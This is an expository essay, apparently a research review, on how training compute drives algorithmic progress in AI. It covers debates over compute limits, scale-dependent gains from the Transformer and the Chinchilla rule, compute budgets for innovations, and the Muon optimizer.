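Some proposals would pause AI development by banning the largest training runs. The first commenter argued that such a ban would not affect the many small runs used for algorithmic progress, even though together they use a lot of compute. In the commenter's view, even a permanent ban on runs larger than today's would at most roughly double the time until very advanced AI, and would probably delay it less than that.

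The second commenter replied that comparing old and new algorithms cannot show what would have happened without more compute, because compute causes algorithmic progress. The commenter argued that ideas are always plentiful, and that researchers need compute to find the good ones through large-scale trial and error. One example was the shortcut connection, which carries a signal past one or more layers. Networks had such connections by the end of the 1980s, but they became standard only after 2015, when researchers could train networks deep enough to need them. In a 2024 interview, the AI writer Gwern similarly described progress in deep learning as compute plus data plus trial and error.

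The first commenter objected that the subject was a ban on large runs while computing kept getting cheaper, not a halt to all growth in compute. Researchers who improve Transformers mostly run small experiments and extrapolate, and they generally know how a large run will turn out before they start it. Another participant pointed out that the largest runs grow so quickly that a "small" experiment can be enormous by the standards of a few years earlier.

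The two positions are partly about different policies, and the history of the winter bears on both. A 1998 rule limiting every neural network to the compute of the largest run described here from that year, the Berkeley group's $6 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP, would have allowed Hinton's pretrained network of 2006 and Glorot and Bengio's experiments on starting weights. Dropout on MNIST and the plain deep network of 2010 would have been at or slightly over the limit. AlexNet used about 80 times the limit, and the first Google LSTM translator used more than 9,000 times. Researchers could therefore have found nearly all of AlexNet's ingredients under the rule, but they could not have combined them at the size that changed researchers' minds about neural networks.

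That would probably have slowed the small experiments too. Many of the people who improved neural networks after 2012 entered the field because of AlexNet, and a smaller group of researchers would have tried fewer ideas.

Freezing all compute at its 1998 level would have done more damage. The LSTM cell and the algebra of starting weights would still have been possible, because both needed very little computing. But the many modest runs behind Glorot and Bengio's results may together have needed more compute than most laboratories had in 1998. The first commenter's argument depends on computing continuing to get cheaper, as it did throughout the winter.

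The commenters' one factual disagreement is over how well small experiments predict large ones, and the record is mixed. LSTM's memory worked on speech as it had on artificial sequences, and dropout carried over from digits to photographs. But on MNIST, SVMs easily beat fully connected networks in 1998, and better starting weights later made almost no difference. A researcher who trusted those results would have dropped two of the most useful ideas of the period. Groups of the time seldom ran experiments at several sizes to see how a method's advantage changed, although the Berkeley speech group did. Researchers who do this routinely should make fewer such mistakes.

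Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, base a forecast on a version of the second commenter's view. They assume that investment in compute also produces algorithmic progress, and conclude that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete must grow in proportion to compute. A slowdown in compute would then slow both algorithmic progress and the growth in task length. Because this conclusion depends on the assumption, it cannot settle the argument.

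### The ideas nobody remembers

Any list of successful ideas from the winter makes research with little compute look more productive than it was. LSTM, convolution and good starting weights are famous because they worked. Most competing ideas are forgotten, along with the computing used to test them. If finding the LSTM cell had required comparing 100 equally plausible designs on the adding task, at 14 hours each on a typical workstation, the search would have taken 58 days, but a history of successes would include only the last 14 hours.

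In 2009 it was hard to predict which methods would succeed. Raina and colleagues correctly saw that year that GPUs would allow far larger networks. They used GPUs to speed up two methods, deep belief networks and sparse coding, which represents each input as a combination of a few learned patterns. Both were leading approaches, and there were good reasons to support pretraining at the time, but within a few years most researchers had moved on to training with labels alone.

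Schmidhuber's history has this bias because he looks for the ancestors of methods that had succeeded by 2022. If another kind of network had succeeded instead, a historian could probably have found ancestors for that one too. The 1991 system that resembled the Transformer was one of many proposals for giving networks a memory, and nothing known at the time showed that it was the one to scale up.

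Hindsight can also make the period look less productive than it was. Some good ideas may have been forgotten before computers were fast enough to test them. The list includes those that people rediscovered, such as mixtures of experts, but nobody knows how many others there were.

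## How much were better algorithms worth at small and at large scale?

For language models, better algorithms saved far more compute at large scale than at small. In experiments with about $10^{15}$ FLOP, a modern Transformer needed roughly an eighth as much compute as an LSTM. For the large models of 2023, a decade of improvements cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of thousands. This estimate is extrapolated, and nobody has observed a saving that large.

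### Gains that change with scale

Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a better algorithm cuts the training compute needed to reach a given result. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write it as a function $f(C)$. If the old algorithm reaches some result with compute $C$, the new one reaches it with $C/f(C)$. For example, if an LSTM needs $8 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP to match a Transformer trained with $10^{15}$ FLOP, then $f(8 \times 10^{15}) = 8$.

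A gain is scale-dependent if $f(C)$ changes with $C$. This happens when two algorithms improve with compute at different rates. A language model's loss, which is the natural logarithm of its perplexity, usually falls as a power of compute towards a floor $E$ that no model can get below. Suppose the old algorithm's loss is $E + aC^{-\alpha}$ and the new one's is $E + bC^{-\beta}$. Then

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1 - \alpha/\beta}.$$

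If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If $\beta$ is larger, the gain grows with compute, and at a small enough $C$ it drops below 1, which means the new algorithm is worse than the old one.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) point out in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that ordinary computer programs behave in the same way. When $N$ is below 1,000, a program that takes $1{,}000N$ steps to process $N$ items is slower than one that takes $N^2$ steps. Someone who only ever had 100 items would be right to prefer the second program.

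### The 1989 network with modern methods

Karpathy (2022), in *Deep Neural Nets*, tested modern methods at the scale of the early digit networks. He rebuilt the AT&T group's 1989 zip-code network and trained it on a laptop in 90 seconds instead of the original three days. The original digits seem to be lost, so he shrank MNIST images to 16 by 16 pixels and drew as many training and test examples as the original dataset had. He then added newer techniques one after another.

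| Version of the network | Passes through the data | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt as in 1989 | 23 | 82 |
| With cross-entropy as the error function | 23 | 87 |
| With AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | 23 | 72 |
| With randomly shifted images | 60 | 43 |
| With dropout and rectified linear units | 80 | 32 |

The final network made 60% fewer errors with the same size and the same original training images, but took almost four times as long to train. The largest improvement came from shifting the images by up to one pixel, which LeCun's group was already doing in 1998.

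These results do not give a compute-equivalent gain. Karpathy found that extra passes alone did not help the original network much, so more training on the same data would probably never have reduced its errors to 32, in which case $f$ has no finite value.

Karpathy also built a tiny Vision Transformer, which reads an image as a series of patches. It had about as many weights and used about as much arithmetic as the 1989 network, but it could not match the convolutional network. Training on 50,000 images instead of 7,291 did help, reducing the errors to 54 with the old methods and 24 with the modern ones. Karpathy concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

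### Estimates that assume one rate for every scale

Most estimates of algorithmic progress measure how quickly the compute needed for a fixed result has fallen. An early study, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), covered logic problems, game playing, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Grace found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware.

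According to OpenAI's summary of Hernandez and Brown's work, the training compute needed to match AlexNet's result had fallen by a factor of 4.3 by 2014, 21 by 2017 and 44 by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu used a statistical model of many published ImageNet results instead of retraining old networks, and estimated that the compute needed halved every nine months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In effect, they assumed that progress multiplies every model's compute by the same factor, whatever its size. After $t$ months,

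$$C_{\text{effective}} = C \times 2^{t/T}.$$

The best-fitting value of $T$ was 8.4 months. They calculated that algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 was worth up to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it contributed more than algorithms did.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a later estimate that combines results from many tests of AI capabilities. The table converts all four estimates to a common form.

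| Estimate | Field | Time for needed compute to halve | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Images | 16 months | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images | 9 months (4 to 25) | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | Text | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many tests | 4.6 months (2 to 12) | 6× |

These estimates are still in use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes the halving times of 8.4 and 9 months in its baseline. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year.

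Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now has doubts about what such numbers measure. In Epoch AI's newsletter, his best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. But he points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold annual growth would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times more efficient, and the two models' designs do not look different enough to explain that. He also accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that one of his models wrongly treats all laboratories as equally skilled at any given time. Correcting this could reduce the growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

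Ho and colleagues warned in their 2024 study that their total might mislead. They did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000 times in their data. They also noted that some new methods might bring little benefit to small models, and that LSTMs and convolutional networks can be more efficient than Transformers at small scale.

### How a Transformer reads a sentence

An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and has to fit everything it will need later into a state of fixed size. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, keeps a separate record of every word and can look back at all of them.

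For each word $i$, the network computes three lists of numbers from learned weights: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query represents what the word is looking for, and the key represents what it has to offer. At position $t$, the network compares the query with the key of every word so far and turns the matches into shares:

$$s_{ti} = \frac{e^{\,q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{\,q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}, \qquad y_t = \sum_{i \le t} s_{ti}\, v_i.$$

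Here $d$ is the length of each key, and $y_t$ is the information the network collects from the text for position $t$. If three words have scaled matches of 2, 0 and 0, their shares are 79%, 11% and 11%, so $y_t$ consists mostly of the first word's value. This step is called self-attention, and a Transformer alternates it with ordinary feedforward layers.

Self-attention connects any two words directly, so an error signal does not have to pass through all the words between them. During training, the network can also process every position at once, which suits graphics processors. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

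Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2 times, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7. That would be about a fifth of all algorithmic progress since 2014, measured in doublings. But their main estimate used a single compute budget of $10^{25}$ FLOP, and their data mixed models of very different sizes.

### What the Transformer was worth at each scale

Gundlach and colleagues first looked for the 22,000-fold gain in small experiments. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, a perplexity of about 200.

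| Modern component | Gain over the older alternative |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary codes for word positions instead of sinusoidal ones | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU neurons instead of GeLU neurons | 1.17× |
| A newer schedule for reducing the step size | less than 1.05× |

The combined gain was smaller than these figures suggest. Undoing four of the changes at once produced a Transformer much like the 2017 original. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern version would have been 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare undoing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car runs badly partly because the engine does not suit the other parts, so the test exaggerates how much engines have improved.

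The full step from an LSTM to the modern Transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain. The group multiplied this by other papers' estimates of the gains from better datasets (3-fold), mixtures of experts (2-fold) and better ways of dividing text into word pieces (1.6-fold). The combined gain was about 76-fold, roughly 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

The group then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same web text, tuning the step size separately for each design. The fitted curves had the form $L = 1.9 + aC^{-\alpha}$:

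| Network | $a$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer in the 2017 style | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

Small differences in $\alpha$ greatly change the compute needed to lower the loss. To halve the part of the loss above 1.9, an LSTM needs about 31,000 times more compute, and a modern Transformer about 1,700 times more. Most of the change in slope came with the Transformer itself, and six years of refinements barely altered the slope.

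A second gain that depended on scale came from a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised researchers with ten times more compute to make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on about 1.9 times more text. In 2022 a DeepMind group found, with a model called Chinchilla, that size and text should grow at about the same rate. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the newer rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at $10^{20}$ FLOP, 3.7 at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ and 46 at $10^{25}$.

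For a large model of 2023, with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their estimate of the total gain since 2012 is

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}360.$$

The factors are the change from LSTM to Transformer, the newer rule for allocating compute, and everything independent of scale. Since gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. By this measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain, and the Transformer alone for 72%. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, by contrast, algorithmic progress may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives for a decade of hardware.

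### How far to trust the extrapolation

The factor of 352 is a projection. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the LSTM experiments stopped below $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the line must be extended more than 100,000-fold to reach the models of 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller, holding the curves in place at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the study, which extrapolated to about $10^{23}$ FLOP, estimated a gain of more than 20,000.

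The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Its training passed error signals back through only 32 steps, a common shortcut, while the Transformer could learn from connections across all 128 words and word pieces in a sequence. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change the LSTM's slope.

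The estimate of the scale-dependent share could also be too low. The study treated mixtures of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 times at $10^{22}$ FLOP, and the other a gain of 20 times at only $10^{20}$ FLOP.

The general finding seems more reliable than any of the totals. Within the range the group tested, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with compute, and most later refinements were worth less than a factor of two.

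### Progress compared with what?

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old algorithm serves as the reference. Suppose a laboratory trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with more compute each time but no new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year. Its gain over an ordinary Transformer would stay at a factor of 2, so the measured rate of progress would be zero.

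In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found that a Transformer could match a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, while a larger Transformer matched Google's better 2016 system with only 9 times less.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the target accuracy. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of ImageNet, the compute needed for 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halves in under three weeks. Older methods would have needed so much compute to reach 88% that almost any improvement looks huge.

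Similar rates of progress can therefore describe different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates, with halving times of six to eight months, agree by coincidence, since two concern the cost of training models and one the cost of running them. Economists who model AI research have the same problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that existing estimates assume that gains do not depend on scale, and lists measurements at several scales among the data that would help most.

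### Would a researcher in the 1990s have noticed?

Epoch AI's newsletter reads two values from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study: a gain of 6.3 times at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times at $3 \times 10^{16}$. A power law through both points has the exponent

$$p = \frac{\ln(26/6.3)}{\ln 30} \approx 0.42, \qquad f(C) \approx 6.3 \left(\frac{C}{10^{15}}\right)^{0.42}.$$

Extended to smaller amounts of compute, the formula gives the Transformer a gain of 1 over the LSTM, or no advantage, at about $1.2 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP. This is about five times what LeNet-5 used in 1998. At LeNet-5's scale the gain is 0.5, so a Transformer would have needed about twice as much compute as an LSTM. A researcher who invented the Transformer in the 1990s and tried it on an ordinary workstation might have found it slightly worse and dropped it. The experiment with a gain of 6.3 would have taken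 more than three years at LeCun's figure of 10 million FLOP/s.

The projection goes well beyond the data. The smallest Transformer in the scaling experiments had about 1.6 million weights and took roughly $6 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP to train, some fifty times more than the crossing point. The newer fits give a similar answer, since the LSTM and modern Transformer curves meet where

$$C^{0.093 - 0.067} = \frac{86.2}{39.7}, \quad \text{or} \quad C \approx 9 \times 10^{12}.$$

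But changing the difference between the exponents by just 0.001 moves the crossing to $3 \times 10^{12}$ or $3 \times 10^{13}$. Both models would be very poor at that scale, with a perplexity of about 1,400, so they would have learned little more than which words are common. The curves describe modern web text, so they are weak evidence about digits or speech. Karpathy's tiny Vision Transformer is more direct evidence for images, and it too performed worse than the older design.

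The largest projects of the period were well above the crossing point. The Montreal language model of 2003 used about $4 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP, at which the formula gives a gain of about 11. If Bengio's group had thought of the Transformer, they could probably have seen that it was better, though each full-size test would have taken weeks.

### Better data as a rival explanation

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Ho and colleagues could not separate the two, because a model that needs less text to reach a given loss may have a better algorithm or better text. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data explains most of the progress. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered text and text written by other models, and they spend heavily on data for the tasks they care about.

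Text from other models can make a small model look very efficient. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, which learned from a larger model, BERT, and kept 97% of its capabilities with only 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the two explanations against each other. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The oldest text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The developers of the newest collection had used a trained classifier to pick out useful pages from a much larger crawl of the web.

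At $10^{19}$ FLOP, the change in data was worth 12 times as much compute and the change in recipe 3.7 times. If the two gains multiplied, they would be worth about 44 times as much. Patel and Han's joint figure of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 15 times over six years, so the gains seem to overlap, as the gains from the Transformer's components did.

This result is more consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' findings than it might seem. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch to the Transformer, the largest change they measured. Both groups found that later changes to the model saved little compute in small experiments. Patel and Han add that many of those changes were still valuable because they kept very large training runs from breaking down.

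Better data, by contrast, may help small models more than large ones. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while large ones can absorb it and may benefit more from quantity. Forethought cites a paper claiming that with enough compute it is best not to filter the data at all. If that is right, Patel and Han's factor of 12 overstates what filtering does for the largest models. But Ho notes that AI capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms.

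### A revised LSTM at large scale

Recurrent networks do not necessarily fall behind, even though the LSTM did poorly in these experiments. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares Transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM. Hochreiter, who developed the original LSTM, is a co-author.

The version they tested stores its memory in a matrix instead of a single number per cell. At each step it updates the matrix using a key, a value and two gates:

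$$S_t = f_t\, S_{t-1} + i_t\, v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

xLSTM updates its matrix memory with Schmidhuber's 1991 rule for writing a network's weights, plus the LSTM's forget and input gates. The gates depend only on the current input, so training can process many steps at once, as in a Transformer. Because the matrix has a fixed size, doubling the length of a text only doubles xLSTM's work, whereas self-attention has to make four times as many comparisons.

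Beck and colleagues trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion weights, using between $2.8 \times 10^{18}$ and $8.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP per run. For the same compute, xLSTM had a lower loss than the Transformer across the whole range. When compute was divided optimally between model size and amount of training text, xLSTMs and Transformers with the same number of weights performed about equally well. But xLSTM uses less compute to relate words to one another, so the same amount of compute can train a larger model. Its advantage grew as the texts got longer.

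The comparison is limited because Beck and colleagues measured loss and speed but not performance on practical tasks, and because their Transformer followed the 2023 Llama 2 design, without a mixture of experts. Some of them also work for NXAI, which develops xLSTM.

Even so, the result suggests that part of the 352-fold gap between the Transformer and an LSTM of the kind available in 2012 comes from features that researchers could later change while keeping a gated memory. However, the new network differs greatly from the 1997 cell. It alternates its memory layers with feedforward layers, as a Transformer does, and its designers could draw on years of experience with training large Transformers.

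## How much computing power does it take to develop a new algorithm today?

The published experiments behind the Transformer took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, 16 million times as much as one training run of LeNet-5, but the researchers ran them on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Some later methods took thousands of times more compute to develop than the Transformer, and others took almost none.

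The Transformer figure comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 or Meta's Llama 3. In language models, pretraining is the main stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. It has little to do with the layer-by-layer pretraining of 2006.

### Thirty-six innovations

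Barnett chose these two models because their developers had published unusually detailed accounts of their training. For each innovation, he added up the training compute of every model in the original paper, including the runs that tested variations. He also estimated the peak speed of the hardware. The table gives some examples.

| Innovation | Purpose | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
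| Byte-pair encoding, 2015 | Divides text into word pieces | $9 \times 10^{18}$ | $2 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Transformer, 2017 | Replaces recurrence with self-attention | $4 \times 10^{19}$ | $8 \times 10^{13}$ |
| ZeRO, 2019 | Spreads stored numbers across processors | Negligible | $5 \times 10^{16}$ |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Computes self-attention faster | $6 \times 10^{20}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ |
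| Chinchilla rule, 2022 | Divides compute between model size and text | $1 \times 10^{23}$ | Unknown |
| Multi-head latent attention, 2024 | Reduces the memory that attention needs | $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ | Unknown |

Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible compute. Most of these are faster ways to do the same mathematics, such as splitting a calculation among many chips. The results are identical, so a few training steps are enough to test the method. But those steps may need many processors. One such method ran on hardware as fast as about 480 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

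For the other 27, the compute used in experiments grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.9 to 3.4. Computing per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so spending on these experiments must have nearly doubled each year. But during the neural-network winter, cheaper hardware could account for nearly all the growth in the compute used for training runs. If the recent trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take $10^{24}$ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

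Part of this growth may reflect how much computing power researchers had rather than how much they needed. Barnett found that groups with faster hardware also used more FLOP, as you would expect if researchers run as many experiments as their machines allow.

### How many would have fitted under a limit?

About half of the innovations could have been developed with the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model (roughly $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP). About half could also have been developed on eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American chip export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

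Applying both limits together would have been stricter, since only about 13 of the 36 innovations clearly meet both by Barnett's figures. The hardware result is less certain because he could estimate hardware for only 23 innovations. Twelve of the remaining 13 used more compute than GPT-2, so they probably ran on large machines too.

Counting innovations also treats them as equally valuable, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for most of the gain since 2012. The Transformer used about a fiftieth of the computing power allowed by the GPT-2 limit, and the Chinchilla experiments used about fifty times the limit.

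The estimates leave out failed runs, preliminary trials, the earlier research each paper built on, and later tests of whether a method still helped in larger models. Closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear unless they published a method that Meta or DeepSeek adopted. Barnett's totals are therefore a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. The innovations could have required less than these totals, since researchers with less compute would have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner.

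### What counts as a small experiment

The comparison with LeNet-5 counts all the experiments reported in the Transformer paper but only one LeNet-5 training run. LeCun's group must have trained its network many times, but even if it did a hundred full runs, the Transformer experiments used 160,000 times as much compute. The median for Barnett's 27 innovations with non-negligible compute is $2.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, about a billion times the LeNet-5 run.

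The time researchers wait for results has changed much less than the amount of computation. At peak speed, the Transformer group's eight processors could have done $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP in under six days, while training LeNet-5 took two to three days. ASCI Red, the fastest computer of 1997, would have needed nearly a year to do the same $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. An experiment run by a few people on one machine can therefore look as modest as one from the 1990s, even though it would have been impractical then.

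Experiments that large laboratories call small can use even more computing power. In a guest post for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson notes that these may run on dozens or hundreds of H100s. A hundred H100s at a third of their peak speed do about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP in a week, ten times the amount used to train GPT-2.

### Why small experiments can mislead

Even experiments of that size do not settle whether a method will help a much larger model. Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's researchers evidently did not trust small tests alone, since they also mentioned "a number of very large de-risking runs" in their discussion of GPT-4.5, which Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*.

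Small tests can also hide a method's benefits. A Transformer layer runs several self-attention operations in parallel, normally each with its own keys and values. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, shares one set of keys and values among them to save memory. Josephson's group found that the method's inventors had tested it mainly on models too small for memory to be a problem, so its benefits were not obvious until models grew.

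Other reported gains were never real, because the older method was poorly tuned in the comparison. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternative optimizers, which are rules for turning slopes into changes of the weights. Earlier papers had reported that several of the alternatives were twice as fast as AdamW. But many of those comparisons used a training recipe in which a better step size alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. When Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer carefully, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

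Comparing two algorithms with the same settings can exaggerate the benefit of the new one. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) changed the strength of weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights towards zero during training. The change reduced the number of steps needed by 30% in a model with 932 million weights, but both versions used the same settings, which may have suited one better than the other. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) repeated the comparison on much smaller models. The new version reduced compute by a factor of 1.52 with shared settings, but by a factor of only 1.03 when each version was tuned separately. This small remaining advantage grew with model size, so Apte's larger model may still have benefited by more than 3%.

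### Muon, an optimizer from a speed contest

Muon is the clearest recent case of a method that moved from small experiments to very large models. Keller Jordan and others developed it in the Modded NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 (a perplexity of about 27) as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Srivastava (2025, *Muon in Modded NanoGPT*) reports that the record has fallen from 45 minutes to about 2.2 minutes, partly through refinements to Muon. Each new record has to beat the best version anyone has found, so it is difficult to make a method look good by comparing it with a weak baseline.

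AdamW adjusts the step for each weight separately. Muon instead treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It first keeps a running total $M$ of recent slopes, which one can write as a sum of simple patterns with strengths $\sigma_i$, and then gives every pattern the same strength:

$$M = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top} \quad \longrightarrow \quad O = \sum_i u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Suppose the slopes for four weights are

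$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5.05 & 4.95 \\ 4.95 & 5.05 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix combines a pattern of strength 10, in which all four weights change together, with one of strength 0.1, in which the diagonal weights move one way and the other two move the opposite way. If the slopes stay steady, AdamW changes all four weights by the same amount, so the weak pattern has no effect on the update. Muon changes only the two diagonal weights, which gives both patterns equal strength. Muon therefore gives a rare but useful pattern more chance to influence the network.

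Finding the strengths exactly would be slow. Muon scales them to at most 1 and then uses matrix multiplication to apply the function

$$f(\sigma) = 3.4445\,\sigma - 4.7750\,\sigma^3 + 2.0315\,\sigma^5$$

to all of them five times. Strengths of 0.01 and 0.9 both end up at about 0.7, which is close enough in practice.

Some of the early evidence for the Muon optimizer took little compute to produce. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the record for training a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip. A 2.6-second run uses at most about $8 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP, roughly a seventh of what the Berkeley speech group used for its largest network in 1998. Language-model speedruns use far more, since even a record run of 2.2 minutes allows up to about $10^{18}$ FLOP, or 400,000 LeNet-5 runs.

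### What Muon needed at large scale

Muon had to be modified to work well at larger scale. Researchers at Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, found that its advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more text. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) trace part of this to weights and layer outputs that grew too large for 16-bit numbers to represent precisely. The size of Muon's steps also depended on the shape of the matrix. If $n$ is the longer side, the typical change to each weight is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a 1,000-by-4,000 matrix gets changes half as large as a 1,000-by-1,000 one.

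Liu and colleagues added weight decay, with strength $\lambda$, and a factor that cancels the effect of shape:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \left( 0.2\sqrt{n}\; O_t + \lambda W_{t-1} \right).$$

With these changes, Muon achieved results comparable to AdamW's with about 52% of the training compute. Moonshot then used it to train a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active at a time, on 5.7 trillion word pieces. That took roughly $10^{23}$ FLOP, about 100,000 times the most that a 2.2-minute speedrun could use.

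The contest produced the main idea, but contestants would have had reason to reject weight decay, one of the two changes that larger runs showed it needed. Srivastava found that ordinary weight decay did more harm than good at the contest's scale, because it slows early progress in return for stability later. A modified version that leaves alone any weight already moving towards zero did help, but that result came after Moonshot had shown that large models needed some form of decay.

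Researchers still disagree about how much computation Muon saves. Wen and colleagues found that its speed-up over AdamW fell from 1.4 times for models with about 0.1 billion weights to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. If the decline continued at that rate, the advantage would vanish at about 3 billion. But *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady speed-up of about 1.4 times from 0.19 to 1.4 billion weights, provided that the step size and weight decay are adjusted correctly as the model grows. Part of the apparent decline may therefore come from settings that don't suit larger models.

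A later variant of Muon supports that explanation. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), researchers tuned it on a mixture-of-experts model with 270 million active weights and used a scaling rule to set the step size for larger models. The larger models still reached AdamW's loss with about half the compute.

Developers have adopted Muon for much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek uses it for most parts of its V4 models because it makes training converge faster and more stably. This is good evidence that Muon works at large scale, though it does not show that the saving is still a factor of two.

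### DeepSeek's research under chip limits

DeepSeek developed its methods while American export controls restricted its access to the best chips. Josephson notes that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, while that of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on the more powerful H100. He attributes DeepSeek's efficiency to its mixture of experts, its memory-saving form of attention and its use of low-precision arithmetic.

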